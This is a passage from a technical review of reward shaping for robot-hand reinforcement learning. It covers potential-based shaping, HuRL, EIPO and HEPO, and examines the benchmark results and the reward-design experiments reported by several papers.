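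### Episode ends, new targets and effort

The cancellation also depends on how an episode ends. If it ends after T steps in a state with a nonzero potential, γ^T Φ(s_T) is left over, and the policy can earn more by stopping in a state with a high potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore requires every terminal state in finite episodes to have a potential of zero. Müller and Kudenko extend this requirement to episodes that a time limit cuts short.

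If the code doesn't set the potential to zero when an episode ends, the incentive to fail can return. In the example, a hand could move the object to 10 cm and wait for the time limit. If the limit is 20 steps and the code leaves the potential at 2, the hand's return is −1 + 1.64 = 0.64, compared with −0.01 for reaching the goal. Waiting gives the higher return for any limit below 70 steps. Some PPO implementations, at a time limit, add the value function's prediction for the state where the episode stopped. In that case the code should keep the ordinary potential, since the prediction already accounts for subtracting it later.

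Negative potentials make drops look attractive. If Φ = −θ, a cube 2 radians from its target has a potential of −2, and dropping it resets the potential to zero, which gives an immediate reward of +2. Holding the cube still forever would earn 0.02 per step, which also totals 2 after discounting, but an inexperienced learner discovers the large immediate reward first. Müller and Kudenko saw something similar on a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, after shifting the potential far below zero. Some runs kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time, and never learned to reach the goal.

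Cube-turning tasks draw a new target after each success. The target is part of the state, so the potential changes with it. With Φ = 1/(θ + 0.1), a success drops the potential from about 5 to about 0.4, and if r is 1, the successful step earns about −3.6. To avoid this, a programmer may compute both potentials from the old target and use the new target from the next step. The hand then keeps about 4.6 for every target it reaches, which works like an extra success bonus. This may work well, but the theorem no longer covers it.

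A later extension of the theorem allows the potential function to change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this extension to keep refining its potential. When the hand leaves a state, the code has to subtract the same value it added when the hand arrived, even if the function has changed since.

Potential-based shaping cannot express a penalty on effort, because two actions can lead from the same state to the same next state with different amounts of force, and F gives both the same reward. Recording the last action as part of the state doesn't help, because the potential would subtract reward for a forceful action and add it back one step later. A penalty on finger posture does depend on the state, but as a potential it cancels in the same way, so it can guide early learning but cannot make a tidy grip more valuable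 than an untidy one. A preference for gentle movement has to go into the task reward, and the theorem then preserves the best policy for the combined objective.

### What shaping can save

The theorem shows that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it doesn't imply that learning will be faster. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) noted in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that people rarely use potential-based shaping, and asked how much experience a shaped reward can save.

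The algorithm takes a rough guess Ṽ of the optimal value V\* from the designer, assumed to be too low by at most a factor β. It scales its exploration bonus by Ṽ, so that it spends less time on unfamiliar states that look unpromising, and caps its value estimate for each state at βṼ. Because the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, the algorithm still converges to the optimal policy.

The saving comes from places the program can stop visiting. Suppose the best available behaviour at a junction is worth 0.9, and the guess for everything to the left is 0.4. With β = 1.5, nothing on the left can be worth more than 0.6. After a few visits the program stops turning left, and it never has to explore the rooms that lie beyond. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the total return lost over T episodes compared with always acting optimally. Ignoring logarithmic factors,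 the main term of their bound is proportional to

$$L\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{N K T},$$

where L is the episode length, K the number of actions, Ṽ_max the highest guess and N the number of states that the guess cannot rule out. For the same algorithm without shaping, the corresponding term has L² in front and counts every state. Ruling out half the states cuts the square root by only 29%, while ruling out 99% cuts it tenfold.

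In simulated mazes, the benefit was greater when the program could rule out more of the maze. It was large in a double corridor, where the program started in the middle and half the maze was irrelevant, and small in a single corridor that led only one way. Guesses with β = 1.2 and 1.5 worked about equally well, but much looser guesses slowed learning, especially where few paths led to the goal.

The proof requires a finite set of states whose visits the program can count, which a robot hand does not have, so the bound carries over less well than the idea behind it. A good shaped reward reduces the experience a hand needs by steering it away from the many finger movements that never touch the object. A reward that only speeds up a search already heading in the right direction saves much less experience.

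Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, locate the problem with potential-based shaping in the discount factor. Even with a perfect potential, where the best action is visible one step ahead, the algorithm still tries to work out consequences over hundreds of steps. Their method, HuRL, shortens the horizon as well. Writing Φ for the designer's guess at V\*, it trains on

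$$\tilde r = r + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\Phi(s'), \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma.$$

At λ = 0 the program considers only the next step and uses the guess for everything after that, while at λ = 1 it ignores the guess and trains on the original task. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, and λ = 0.95 reduces this to about 17. HuRL starts with a low λ and raises it towards 1 as the program gains experience.

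While λ is below 1, the optimal policy can change. Cheng and colleagues split the shortfall from the best possible return into *regret*, which here means imperfect learning of the shortened task, and *bias*, which comes from solving the shortened task in place of the real one. If the guess is within ε of V\* everywhere, apart from a constant, the bias is at most

$$\left(\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^2 \varepsilon.$$

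At λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 the factor is about 35, so an error of 0.01 could reduce the return by up to 0.35 in a task where success is worth 1. This worst-case bound is loose, since the formula gives ε at λ = 1, where the bias is actually zero. How the guess orders states matters more than the exact values it assigns them. In a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues used the value function of a random policy as the guess and recovered the optimal policy at λ = 0.5, because the guess rose in the right direction. When they used the value function of a short-sighted policy instead, the program went in the wrong direction, even though that policy scored better than the random one from the starting state.

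Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five simulated control tasks, with 30 training runs for each method. HuRL learned faster than soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, though the gain was minor on one task and HuRL may have settled on a worse solution on another. Soft actor-critic did worse with the same guesses added as a potential than with no guesses. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to soft actor-critic's sensitivity to the scale of the rewards, which the potential changed, and to the horizon not being shortened.

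On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the best schedule kept λ at about 0.95 throughout, and raising it above 0.98 lowered performance. Training therefore never returned to the original task, so the faster learning came from giving up the guarantee.

### Potentials in recent manipulation work

Several recent robot projects use potential-based shaping, mostly with a potential learned from images or demonstrations. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) adds one to a yes-or-no reward on real robots specifically to avoid reward hacking. *Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field* (2026) trains a robot to move an object into a pose from which it can grasp it. According to the paper, directly rewarding closeness to such a pose can slow learning because credit arrives late, so it uses the closeness as a potential instead.

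Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, provide the most direct evidence that the exact form matters. Their potential is a learned estimate of progress, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion. Many designers would simply reward the increase, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), as OpenAI's distance term does. Without the γ, the sum no longer cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)] = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

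The last term rewards the robot for every step it spends in a high-progress state. Tan and colleagues argue that this encourages the robot to stop in a safe, nearly finished state rather than risk the final move.

The size of the effect depends on the risk. Suppose a robot holds a part at progress 0.9, and a failed insertion would leave it at 0.3 for the rest of the episode. If the robot's only reward is the change in progress, trying gains 0.1 or loses 0.6, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 86%. Adding a reward of 1 for completion lowers the threshold to 35%. With the correct potential form and the same completion reward, trying is worthwhile at any chance of success above zero.

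On three real-robot tasks, Tan and colleagues' full method succeeded in 85.0% of trials on average. Without the potential form, success fell to 41.3%, and they report that the robot reached "good-enough" states and stayed there, as the formula predicts. However, the learned model is also used to judge when the task is complete, at an estimated progress of 0.95, so the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy for passing that test, not for actually completing the task.

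The simulation results also fit the theory. Across ten tasks, training with the potential reached 81.0% success and training on the success signal alone reached 79.9%, but the potential cut the number of episodes needed to get most of the way to those rates from 560 to 395. The gap in success was much wider on the real robots, 95.2% against 68.0%, but the 68.0% came from a different training method, so shaping may account for only part of the gap.

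*Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains PPO on eight manipulation tasks with a binary success reward plus shaping from a learned potential. On a door-closing task outside the model's training data, an expert has to move away before closing the door. The predicted reward falls during this detour and peaks only at the end. Used as a potential, this prediction penalizes the robot during the detour and makes up for the penalty when the door closes. The wrong potential makes exploration harder, but the shaping guarantee still holds, so closing the door remains the best policy.

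These experiments compare the potential form with a bare success signal or a flawed progress reward. They don't show whether it would help to replace a carefully tuned h, like those in the hand benchmarks. Lee and colleagues argue that preserving the optimal policy is the wrong aim for that purpose, because it does not imply any improvement over the heuristic policy. In their 29-task comparison, potential-based shaping and HuRL both scored poorly.

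## What happens when training uses both signals?

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy by making the added rewards cancel out. Engineers who want to train on both signals usually do something simpler and add them together, with a weight λ on the shaped reward. Two more elaborate methods, EIPO and HEPO, add a constraint that the task return must not fall below some standard. Together with training on one signal alone, that makes five options:

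| What training maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| J | The policy never reaches a first success to learn from |
| H | The policy earns more by failing |
| J + λH | A weight that suits one task does not suit another |
| J + H, with J as high as the best policy for J can get (EIPO) | The policy that sets the standard may never succeed |
| J + H, with J at least as high as the heuristic policy's (HEPO) | The heuristic policy may itself fail |

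### Why one weight does not suit every task

Two conflicts in the benchmark code show how much the right weight can vary. The first is in ShadowHandOver, the passing task, where a failed catch with the right rotation earned more shaped reward (0.67 per step) than a successful catch that was half a turn off (0.44). Adding the success signal r gives the successful catch another 1 per step, so it earns more in total whenever λ, the weight on the shaped reward, is below 1/0.23, or about 4.3. Setting λ = 1 easily meets this condition.

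In the cube-turning task, the same weight has almost no effect. With an assumed success bonus of 250 inside h, a hand earned more by waiting beside its target if each new target took more than about 98 steps to reach. At λ = 1, adding r raises the bonus from 250 to 251, which moves that threshold by less than one step. Waiting can add at most 400λ in total, so reaching the target is the better choice however long it takes only if 1 + 250λ is at least 400λ, or λ is at most 1/150.

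A λ of 1/150 would also rank the two catches correctly, but it would leave the hands in ShadowHandOver with very little guidance. Moving the object from 30 cm to 29 cm away would add about 0.00003 to the reward, compared with 1 for a success. Many PPO implementations rescale advantages, so the small size of this increase may not matter before the first success. After that, chance variation in r could easily obscure the guidance from h.

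Recent manipulation projects set the weight differently. *DenseReward* uses the maximum episode length to scale its learned reward, so that the total dense reward over an episode is comparable to the reward for completing the task. The combination matched or outperformed PPO trained on the success signal alone. *Res-HIL* (2026), which lets a person correct the robot during training, uses a hand-set weight. It penalises the steps just before each intervention, with smaller penalties for earlier steps, and counts only the first few interventions in an episode. In an invented example, if the penalty were 0.1 and halved with each step back, three interventions would subtract less than 0.6, so the reward for success would still outweigh the penalties.

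*LaGEA* (2025) adds a dense signal from a vision-language model only at steps where the robot has not succeeded, and fades it out by lowering its weight as the success rate rises. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) comes close to training on J alone. For tasks such as pinching a cube or screwing in a light bulb, it rewards success and adds small penalties on joint speed and abrupt actions. These penalties are the same for every task. However, the task of putting a plate in a dish rack also has a reward for returning to the starting pose afterwards.

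### EIPO: matching a policy trained on success

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, designed extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO) to adjust the weight automatically. They worked mainly on Atari games, where the extra reward is a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus has the same purpose as h and can cause the same problem. In a small maze, they put the goal at the top and scattered dots along the bottom corridor, moving the dots every episode so the corridor always looked new. A policy trained on the sum of both rewards kept exploring the corridor and did worse than one trained on the goal reward alone.

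With the game score as r and the bonus as h, EIPO solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi').$$

The bonus can then affect only the choice between policies that are equally good at the game. Since nobody knows the highest possible J in advance, EIPO trains a second policy, π_J, on J alone and uses π_J's current performance as the standard. EIPO gives the game score more weight when the main policy falls behind π_J and less when it is ahead. One policy plays while the other learns from its episodes, and they swap roles when the objective stops improving.

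In the maze, the weight on the goal fell for the first half million steps, while the program was still searching. It rose after about a million steps, once the program had found the goal.

Chen, Hong and colleagues compared methods on 61 games using the *probability of improvement*, the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another, averaged over games. Adding the bonus with a fixed weight had a 49% chance of beating training on the score alone, while EIPO had a 65% chance. They also tried several fixed weights on a few games, and no weight worked well on all of them. A bonus about as large as the game score helped a lot in *James Bond* but worsened results in *Yars' Revenge*.

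EIPO also had a 59% chance of beating an exploration bonus that faded steadily during training. In most games, EIPO gave more weight to the score over time. In some, such as *Carnival*, it shifted back towards exploration late in training, which a steadily fading bonus cannot do, and performance then jumped.

Another comparison suggests that the constraint itself mattered. A method that kept two policies similar, but did not require the main policy to match the other's score, did no better than a fixed weight.

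Chen, Hong and colleagues suggested that EIPO might also work for reward shaping. One difficulty for robot hands is that a policy trained on success alone may never succeed. If its return, J(π_J), is zero, every policy satisfies EIPO's constraint, so the constraint has no effect.

### HEPO: matching the heuristic policy

Lee and colleagues presented heuristic-enhanced policy optimisation (HEPO) in 2024, in the paper that supplied most of the reward code in the earlier sections. HEPO takes its standard from the heuristic policy, π_H:

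$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H).$$

On hand tasks, π_H usually has a nonzero success rate, so the constraint rules out some policies. It can always be satisfied, because π_H itself satisfies it.

PPO can't handle a constraint directly, so Lee and colleagues turn it into a price. They introduce a multiplier α, which is never negative, and write

$$L(\pi, \alpha) = J(\pi) + H(\pi) + \alpha\,\bigl(J(\pi) - J(\pi_H)\bigr).$$

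This expression is called the *Lagrangian*. Training adjusts the policy π to increase it and α to decrease it. If π falls short of the standard, the bracket is negative, so α rises, which increases the penalty for the shortfall. If π is above the standard, a smaller α reduces L, so α falls until it reaches zero.

For a fixed α, the term αJ(π_H) does not depend on π. Leaving it out and collecting the terms in J gives

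$$\max_{\pi}\; (1+\alpha)\,J(\pi) + H(\pi).$$

Both returns are discounted sums over the same steps, so this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of (1 + α)r + h at each step. Dividing by 1 + α shows that it is also the same as a fixed weighting with λ = 1/(1 + α). HEPO therefore starts at λ = 1 when α is zero, and can only reduce the relative weight of the shaped reward from there. (One line of the derivation in the paper's appendix has −α where it should have +α, but the next line is correct.)

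The slope of L with respect to α is J(π) − J(π_H), so each update moves α in the opposite direction:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \alpha - \eta\,[J(\pi) - J(\pi_H)]\bigr),$$

where η is the step size. The table follows α over six updates with invented returns and η = 5, which is far larger than a real step size.

| Update | J(π) | J(π_H) | Change in α | New α | Reward for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
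| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | +1.00 | 1.00 | 2r + h |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.75 | 1.75 | 2.75r + h |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.75 | 2.75r + h |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.25 | 2.25r + h |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25r + h |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.50 | −1.10 | 0 | r + h |

At the third update, π has caught up with π_H, but α stays at 1.75 because it falls only when π is ahead. After the sixth update, α is zero, so success no longer gets extra weight. If π could now increase its shaped return by succeeding less often, J(π) might fall from 0.72 to 0.50 before α began to rise again. The constraint protects the level of success that π_H has reached, which may be well below π's best.

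### Two policies, one pool of experience

HEPO trains π and π_H at the same time. In each round, each policy runs half of the episodes, and both learn from all of them. HEPO uses the same total amount of simulation as ordinary PPO, but has two policies to store and update.

Each policy in HEPO learns partly from the other's actions, so HEPO weights each of those actions by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of choosing it. If π_H chose an action with probability 0.2 and π would have chosen it with probability 0.24, the action counts 1.2 times as much when π learns from it. PPO's clipping limits how far this ratio can influence an update. The weighting doesn't correct for differences in how often each policy puts the hand in a given situation, so it works best while the two policies behave similarly.

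HEPO also uses the shared episodes to estimate J(π) − J(π_H), which it needs to update α. Let V(s) be the expected task return from state s under π_H. When π acts, the advantage of its action relative to π_H is r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). When these advantages are discounted and summed over an episode, the V terms cancel as the potentials do in potential-based shaping, leaving the actual task return minus V(s_0). If V(s_0) is 0.40 and π achieves a return of 0.60, the sum is 0.20, which is π's lead over π_H in that episode. HEPO makes the same estimate in reverse, using π's value function to compute the advantages of π_H's actions, and averages the two.

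These estimates are noisy enough to make α unstable, so Lee and colleagues pass the median of the last eight to Adam, a standard method for choosing the size of each update. They start α at zero and use a step size of 0.01.

### What the constraint can and cannot do

If training were perfect, HEPO's constraint would make no difference. Let π\* be the best policy for J + H. Since π\* is at least as good as π_H on the sum,

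$$J(\pi^*) + H(\pi^*) \ge J(\pi_H) + H(\pi_H).$$

But π_H is the best policy for H, so H(π_H) ≥ H(π\*). The two inequalities can both hold only if J(π\*) ≥ J(π_H). The best policy for J + H therefore satisfies HEPO's constraint, and the same argument works for any positive λ.

HEPO's problem thus has the same exact solution as adding the two signals with λ = 1. EIPO's constraint, by contrast, rules out any policy that gives up task return for shaped return. HEPO can help only because real training is imperfect and may leave a policy trained on J + H with a lower task return than π_H. In that case, α increases the weight on success until the policy's task return matches that of π_H.

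This also limits how far HEPO can prevent reward hacking. Suppose a slow hand gets more reward in the cube-turning task for waiting beside the target than for reaching it. The heuristic policy then learns to wait, so J(π_H) is zero and every policy satisfies the constraint. Waiting still earns more under r + h, since r adds only 1 to a bonus of 250. HEPO, which Lee and colleagues present as a way to mitigate reward hacking, can do so only if the heuristic policy succeeds often enough to set a useful standard.

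### The comparison on 29 tasks

Lee and colleagues tested seven methods on nine Isaac Gym tasks and 20 Bi-DexHands tasks, with five training runs per task for each method. They normalised the task returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the heuristic policy scores 1, then took the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. With 145 runs per method, this drops about 36 at each end. It prevents a few very high scores from dominating the result, but a method could also fail completely on seven tasks without any of those 35 zeros entering the average.

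| Method | Interquartile mean | Probability of beating H alone |
|---|---|---|
| HEPO | 1.13 | 62% |
| H alone | 0.98 | 50% |
| J + H, with λ = 1 | 0.84 | about 40% |
| HuRL | 0.70 | just under 30% |
| EIPO | 0.27 | 29% |
| J alone | 0.17 | 17% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.02 | about 12% |

HEPO was the only method to improve on the heuristic policy, and the confidence interval for its 62% is entirely above 50%. The improvement is modest, since a method that won every comparison on a quarter of the tasks and half of the comparisons on the rest would score about the same. As in the earlier drawer example, a higher score can also mean faster successes rather than more of them.

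Policies trained on J + H did slightly worse than those trained on H alone. By the argument above, this could not happen if both were optimal. Unless the difference is due to chance, adding the success signal must have made the search harder in some tasks.

EIPO's low score is more likely to come from its training data than from an empty constraint alone. EIPO's main policy learns from episodes run by π_J, which provide little useful data if π_J has learned nothing. An empty constraint alone doesn't explain the score, because if π_J never succeeds, α should drop to zero and leave EIPO training on J + H, which scored 0.84.

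### How fair was the comparison?

The 29 tasks include several that have nothing to do with manipulation. The appendix of Lee and colleagues makes it possible to sort them:

| Type of task | Number | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | 3 | Dense, for progress or for matching a target velocity |
| Flying robots | 2 | Dense, for closeness to a target |
| Robot arm with a gripper | 2 | Success test |
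| One robot hand | 2 | Success test |
| Two robot hands | 20 | Success test, with half marks in two tasks |

The five walking and flying tasks have no sparse success signal, so they provide little evidence about combining one with a shaped reward. However, they cannot account for HEPO's entire advantage. For HEPO to reach 62% overall, its average on the 24 manipulation tasks must be between about 54%, if it won every comparison on the other five tasks, and about 75%, if it lost them all. At the lower end, the advantage might not be statistically significant.

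HEPO also trains on r, the quantity used to score it, while the heuristic policy never receives r directly. In most Bi-DexHands tasks, the shaped reward does not include a success bonus. Training on r gives HEPO an advantage over H alone, but it can't explain HEPO's lead over J + H, EIPO or potential-based shaping, which all receive r too.

A policy may get a higher task return by doing worse on something that only h measures. An arm can pass the drawer's success test by hooking its finger behind the handle, and an object can arrive upside down and still count as a success in the passing task. Lee and colleagues do not report shaped returns for the two policies, so their results cannot show whether HEPO's policy succeeded more often at the expense of style, rotation or gentle movement.

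The fixed weighting, J + H, might have done better with a different λ. Lee and colleagues tuned λ on three tasks (a four-legged walker called Ant, FrankaCabinet and AllegroHand) and used the best value, 1, on all 29. Two of these three tasks already have a success bonus in h and the third has a dense task reward, so none resembles a typical Bi-DexHands task. On the same three tasks, the results for J + H depended heavily on λ, while HEPO did well over a wide range of values. The comparison therefore shows that HEPO can beat a single weight that is not tuned for each task, but not that it would beat one that is. Avoiding that tuning is, however, much of HEPO's appeal.

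Potential-based shaping was at an even greater disadvantage because the experiment used the raw shaped reward, h, as the potential. In the cube-turning task, h goes far outside the range from 0 to 1 that Müller and Kudenko suggest. With the values assumed earlier, it jumps from 5 to about 255 when the cube reaches its target, then falls to about 0.4 when the new target appears. With γ = 0.99, the shaping term therefore adds about 247 to the reward on the successful step and subtracts about 255 on the next. The reward of 1 for success is tiny compared with these changes.

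Some of the shaped rewards also include penalties on actions, which the theorem does not cover. Lee and colleagues conclude that the guarantee of an unchanged optimal policy rarely holds in practice, but training that stops short of the optimum cannot test that guarantee. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that these particular shaped rewards make poor potentials for PPO.

HuRL has a similar problem, since it uses the same raw reward as a guess at long-run value. In a separate test with HuRL's own code and a different learning algorithm, HEPO only matched HuRL on the hardest task, where a simulated arm reaches for a target with sparse rewards. That is a respectable result for HEPO, because only HuRL's settings were tuned for the task. It also suggests that HuRL's weak score on the 29 tasks is partly due to the guesses at long-run value it was given.

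### Rewards written by twelve students

A separate experiment tested HEPO on the less polished drawer-opening rewards from the twelve graduate students mentioned earlier. Half of the students had developed their rewards by training with HEPO and half with PPO, so that the collection would not favour either algorithm. Lee and colleagues then trained new policies with both algorithms on all twelve rewards.

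HEPO had an interquartile mean score of 0.94, where 1 is the score of a policy trained on the benchmark's own shaped reward. Training on the students' rewards alone had an interquartile mean of 0.44, and HEPO had a 73% chance of beating it. Potential-based shaping and HuRL both had an interquartile mean of zero.

The averages for individual rewards are more informative than the summary:

| Students' rewards | Shaped reward alone | HEPO |
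|---|---|---|
| Five of the twelve | 1.49 to 1.62 | 2.09 to 2.16 |
| One | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| One | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| One | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| One | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Three, including both with the wrong sign on distance | 0.00 | 0.00 |

HEPO did better on nine of the twelve rewards, although it barely got above zero on one of those nine. It failed completely on both rewards that encouraged the arm to move away from the cabinet. With rewards like these, the heuristic policy almost never opens the drawer, so it isn't a useful standard for HEPO to beat and provides almost no successful episodes for HEPO to learn from.

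HEPO helped most when the shaped reward alone led to some success but not much. Across the twelve rewards, Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9 between HEPO's average score and the shaped reward's score on its own, and they say HEPO is likely to improve with better heuristics. The table suggests a threshold more than a steady relationship. With a reward that scored only 0.30 on its own, HEPO scored 1.68, compared with about 2.1 with the best rewards.

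Five students wrote rewards that beat the benchmark's own reward by about 50%, even without HEPO. Some or all of the gain may come from opening the drawer sooner. If two policies always open the drawer and then hold it open, and γ is 0.99, the one with 2.1 times the task return opens it about 74 steps sooner.

The summary scores also do not fit the individual averages well. Dropping the top and bottom three of the twelve averages and taking the mean of the rest gives about 1.49 for HEPO and 0.73 for the shaped reward alone. The published figures trim individual runs instead of averages, but this seems unlikely to explain a difference this large. HEPO's score is about twice as high in both calculations, so the comparison between the methods is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

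The 0.94 comes from an experiment on one gripper task with students' rewards, while the 1.13 comes from an experiment on 29 tasks with the benchmarks' own rewards. Comparing the two numbers therefore doesn't show which setting suits HEPO better.

### Is it the constraint that helps?

HEPO both adjusts the weight on success through α and lets the main policy learn from the heuristic policy's episodes. The shared episodes could help even without any constraint by acting as demonstrations, because they may contain successes that the main policy has not yet achieved on its own.

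Lee and colleagues tested two variations of HEPO on Ant, FrankaCabinet and AllegroHand. Replacing π_H with a policy trained on success alone made results much worse, sometimes worse than training on H alone. Letting the policies take turns collecting data, as in EIPO, caused a drop in the middle of training from which performance did not fully recover, which shows that the way HEPO collects data matters. The result of replacing π_H is harder to interpret because the replacement changes both the constraint and half of the episodes.

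The step size for α also raises doubt about how much the constraint matters. The paper gives 0.01, but Improbable AI's command for running HEPO sets it to 0.0001. Adam usually changes a parameter by at most about the step size in each update. If the code makes one update per round of training, α could reach at most about 0.15 in the 1,500 rounds recommended for FrankaCabinet, and about 1 in the 10,000 recommended for each Bi-DexHands task. At 0.15, the reward is 1.15r + h, so training would be close to maximizing J + H. With the paper's step size, α could reach about 15 on FrankaCabinet, and the constraint could have a large effect.

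If the published results came from the smaller step size, most of the benefit on the drawer task probably came from sharing episodes. A simple control would be to run HEPO with α fixed at zero, so the policies still share experience but nothing enforces the constraint. The published HEPO experiments do not include this control, but Chen, Hong and colleagues included a roughly similar one for EIPO, a method that kept the policies similar without a constraint.

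Even with a large α, HEPO does not guarantee that the final policy beats the heuristic policy. The constraint uses noisy estimates, and it compares π with a π_H that HEPO trains alongside it on shared data. This π_H may be better or worse than a heuristic policy trained separately. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that HEPO converges to the optimal policy, and even a policy that maximised J + H might not maximise J.

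There is some evidence that HEPO works beyond robotics. Lee and colleagues tested it with a curiosity bonus as h on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare, and it did better than EIPO. HEPO also reached about the same score with a fifth as many frames as PPO with the same bonus, which had used two billion. These results come from the group that developed HEPO, two of whose members also worked on EIPO.

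No other group appears to have published a replication on the robot tasks. The code is public, and each training run fits on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 2080 Ti. Running HEPO with and without a fixed α five times on each of the 22 robot-hand tasks would take 220 runs.

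## Can success scores be used to write and tune the shaped reward?

HEPO changes the weight given to success but not the shaped reward, h, so it could not compensate for the student rewards that had the wrong sign. The success score can also guide changes to h itself. An *inner loop* trains a policy on a candidate h. An *outer loop* then measures how well that policy does the task and keeps, edits or discards the candidate.

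Write π_h for the policy that training on h produces, and S for the task score, usually a success rate. The outer loop looks for

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} S(\pi_h),$$

where 𝓗 is the set of rewards the designer is willing to try. The policy π_h is whatever PPO finds in the time allowed, which may be far from the best policy for h. A reward that leaves the search stuck therefore scores as badly as one that invites gaming, and nobody has to work out which of the two happened. A reward that taught the arm to flip the Lego brick would score zero on finished stacks, and the outer loop would drop it.

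A sparse score is good enough because the outer loop only compares finished policies. But at least one candidate has to succeed sometimes, because the outer loop can't choose between candidates that all score zero.

### People as the outer loop

Most engineers already do this by hand. In a survey of 24 practitioners reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The paper then tests how well trial and error works on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

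Booth and colleagues first trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by score. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 reshuffled the ranking almost completely. The rank correlation was 0.07, so the two rankings agreed on the order of about 53% of pairs (ignoring ties), compared with 50% by chance. For a set of 107 rewards, the correlation was 0.25 between the rankings under PPO and A2C, a related algorithm, and −0.04 between those under PPO and DDQN, a less closely related one.

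These correlations probably exaggerate the problem, since the ranking of rewards that produce almost no learning is random. Individual cases are more convincing. For example, over 1,000 training runs, one reward scored about seven times as much with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and offered a bonus for the ten best agents. Sixteen (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task for at least some placements of food and water. Most participants (83%) chose rewards by rating how good each state was, and few thought about how reward adds up over time. One gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy for that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. The same kind of mistake lets a robot hand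 collect reward by waiting beside its target.

Booth and colleagues also reported that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward to their algorithm or its settings. These 22 were the participants who tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid at least for the easy placements. A reward counted as overfitted if an earlier attempt by the same person beat it by 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes with any of three standard algorithms. That is a margin of only four steps per episode, and a typical participant had about three earlier attempts, each tested with three algorithms, which gave about nine chances to exceed it. The test also replaced each participant's own algorithm with standard versions, so it can't distinguish a reward that suited only one setup from a reward that was simply a worse choice. Some of the gaps were still large. With DDQN, one participant's discarded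 reward kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, compared with 0.2 for the submitted one.

Nearly all participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the success signal alone. For PPO, the success signal was the best of the 107 rewards. A grid task with four reward values is much simpler than controlling a robot hand, where learning from success alone is slow, but the experiment does show that experienced people make these mistakes even with such a simple reward.

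### Evolving the weights

*DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) automated the outer loop for a simulated Allegro Hand on a seven-jointed arm. The robot had to pick up an object and then hold it at a given place, throw it into a container, or move it through a series of positions and orientations. Two further tasks used two arms, with each target placed so that the robot had to pass the object between hands.

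An engineer wrote the terms of the shaped reward. The hand receives reward for moving closer to the object, lifting it, and bringing it closer to the target, plus a bonus of 1,000 for success. The distance terms add reward only when the distance falls below its previous minimum for that attempt, so the hand gets no reward for waiting near the target.

*Population-based training* then adjusts the weights while the policies learn. Eight policies train in parallel, and every 20 million steps each one is ranked against the others by score. The top 30% continue unchanged. The middle 40% keep their networks but have some settings randomly multiplied or divided by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5. The bottom 30% get the network and settings of a policy from the top group, and then some of those settings are changed. The settings include five reward weights and PPO hyperparameters such as the discount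 factor.

The score has to allow for the success tolerance, which starts at 7.5 cm for each policy and shrinks by 10% whenever the policy averages more than three successes in a row. With t for the current tolerance in centimetres and N for the number of consecutive successes, the score in the precise tasks is

$$S = \begin{cases} \dfrac{7.5 - t}{6.5} + 0.01N & \text{if } t > 1, \\[2mm] 1 + N & \text{if } t = 1. \end{cases}$$

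A policy with three successes in a row at 4 cm scores 0.57, and one with two in a row at 1 cm scores 3.

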